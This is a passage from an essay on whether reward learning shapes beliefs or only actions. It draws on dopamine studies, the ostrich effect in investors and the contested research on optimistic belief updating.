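Results from Takahashi and colleagues, also from 2017, are harder to reconcile with a strict division between belief and reward learning. Rats' dopamine neurons responded when the flavour of their milk was switched without warning, even though the rats liked both flavours about equally. *Multiple associative structures created by reinforcement and incidental statistical learning mechanisms* (2019) likewise notes that prediction errors in the dopamine system reflect what an outcome is as well as how much it is worth. If so, dopamine may help train a model of the world, and researchers can't assume that a brain region that receives it learns only from reward.

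Dopamine may help an animal decide which situations to treat as different. When a tone has always come before food and the food then stops, the animal's response to the tone fades but often returns later or in another place, so the animal has not simply forgotten the connection. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes a theory in which the large prediction errors when the food first stops lead the animal to infer that it is in a new situation with its own rules. In support of the theory, when experimenters reduced the errors by stopping the food gradually, the old response was less likely to return.

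On this theory, errors about reward shape beliefs, so the strictest version of Byrnes's division would be wrong. But these errors need not produce wishful thinking. In the example, an unwelcome surprise makes the animal notice that the world has changed, rather than go on believing in the food.

### People who would rather not know

Human behaviour may also show whether this division exists. If reward trained only actions, people would avoid unwelcome information but wouldn't engage in wishful thinking. If it also trained beliefs, they would do both.

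In 2009, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi examined how often Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts. The investors looked more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling, which the researchers called the ostrich effect. Alexander's Bitcoin investor never misreads a red arrow as a green one, while real investors seem to avoid looking at the arrow, which means they must already suspect that it is red.

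Such investors might also have practical reasons, since someone who plans to sell at a profit needs to check a rising market more closely than a falling one. Charpentier and colleagues ruled out that explanation in a 2018 laboratory study of lotteries, in which participants could choose whether to find out the result but knowing it could not change what they won or lost. They chose to find out more often when they expected a gain. Some also gave up money to learn about likely gains or to stay ignorant of likely losses.

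Knowing the result could not have helped anyone in that study make a better decision. It mattered to them because of how it felt, as it did to the reader of the crime novel.

Charpentier and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in reward regions depended on whether the news was likely to be good, but the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to the opportunity to find out either way. This is consistent with Byrnes's general idea that the brain has more than one signal for looking, although he proposed a different region.

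Both studies show people avoiding information. An agent of design (c) could do the same, since its reward learner chooses where to look. Both studies also involved real money, and the investors acted in private, so a wish to make a good impression is an unlikely explanation.

### Whether people believe good news more readily

Sharot and colleagues reported evidence of wishful thinking in 2011. They asked people to estimate their own chance of suffering various misfortunes, such as a burglary, then told them the average person's chance and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. Everyone had seen the figures, so a choice not to look could not explain the difference, and reward appeared to be influencing belief.

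In 2016, Shah and colleagues argued that this pattern was a statistical artefact. Consider a woman who thinks that the average chance of a burglary is 40 per cent. She has good locks, so she puts her own chance at half the average, or 20 per cent. She has no bias, and whatever the true average turns out to be, she will halve it:

| Average she is told | How the experiment classifies it | Her new estimate | Change |
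|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good news (below her 20%) | 5% | Down 15 points |
| 30% | Bad news (above her 20%) | 15% | Down 5 points |

Both figures are 10 points from her own estimate, but she appears to accept the good news eagerly and reject the bad. The second figure counted as bad news only because the experiment compared it with that estimate. It should have compared the figure with the 40 per cent she had thought was the average, which would have made it good news too.

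The same arithmetic provides a test using pleasant events, such as winning a prize. A lower figure would then be bad news, and the same unbiased woman would look like a pessimist. A genuine optimist should favour good news about both pleasant and unpleasant events. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments, but they warned that every available method of analysis had important weaknesses.

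Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained in tests they had designed to meet these objections, including an analysis that accounted for what people had believed about the average. But in 2022, Burton and colleagues, including Shah, found similar lopsided updating for neutral events, where neither direction was good news. Hope alone therefore can't explain the effect. Their result does not rule out a real bias in some circumstances, but it makes the standard experiment a poor way to demonstrate one.

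Participants' stated estimates may also differ from what they believe. Someone might say "10 per cent" to sound cheerful or to comfort themselves, while privately expecting something worse. A fairer test would pay people for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, so that a comforting answer would lose them money. Some doubt would remain, because a person might give up a small payment for the comfort.

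In the comments on Alexander's post, one reader suggested that biased beliefs are useful because people argue more persuasively for what they sincerely believe. Alexander replied that evolution would still need a way to build this bias into the brain. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which make proteins for basic cell functions, so it would be hard for them to specify a self-serving way of handling evidence. If reward already trained some beliefs, evolution would have needed little further genetic change to produce self-deception.

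But reward could produce the same result by training only what people look at. Suppose there are ten good articles about a tax, five for it and five against. A wealthy reader who dislikes the tax reads all five against it and one in favour. If the reader treats these six as a fair sample, the case against the tax will look five times as strong as the case for it, even if the reader weighs each article correctly. A perfect Bayesian would allow for how the articles were chosen, but a person who does not will end up with a comfortable and mistaken belief, even though reward never trained the part of the brain that learned it.
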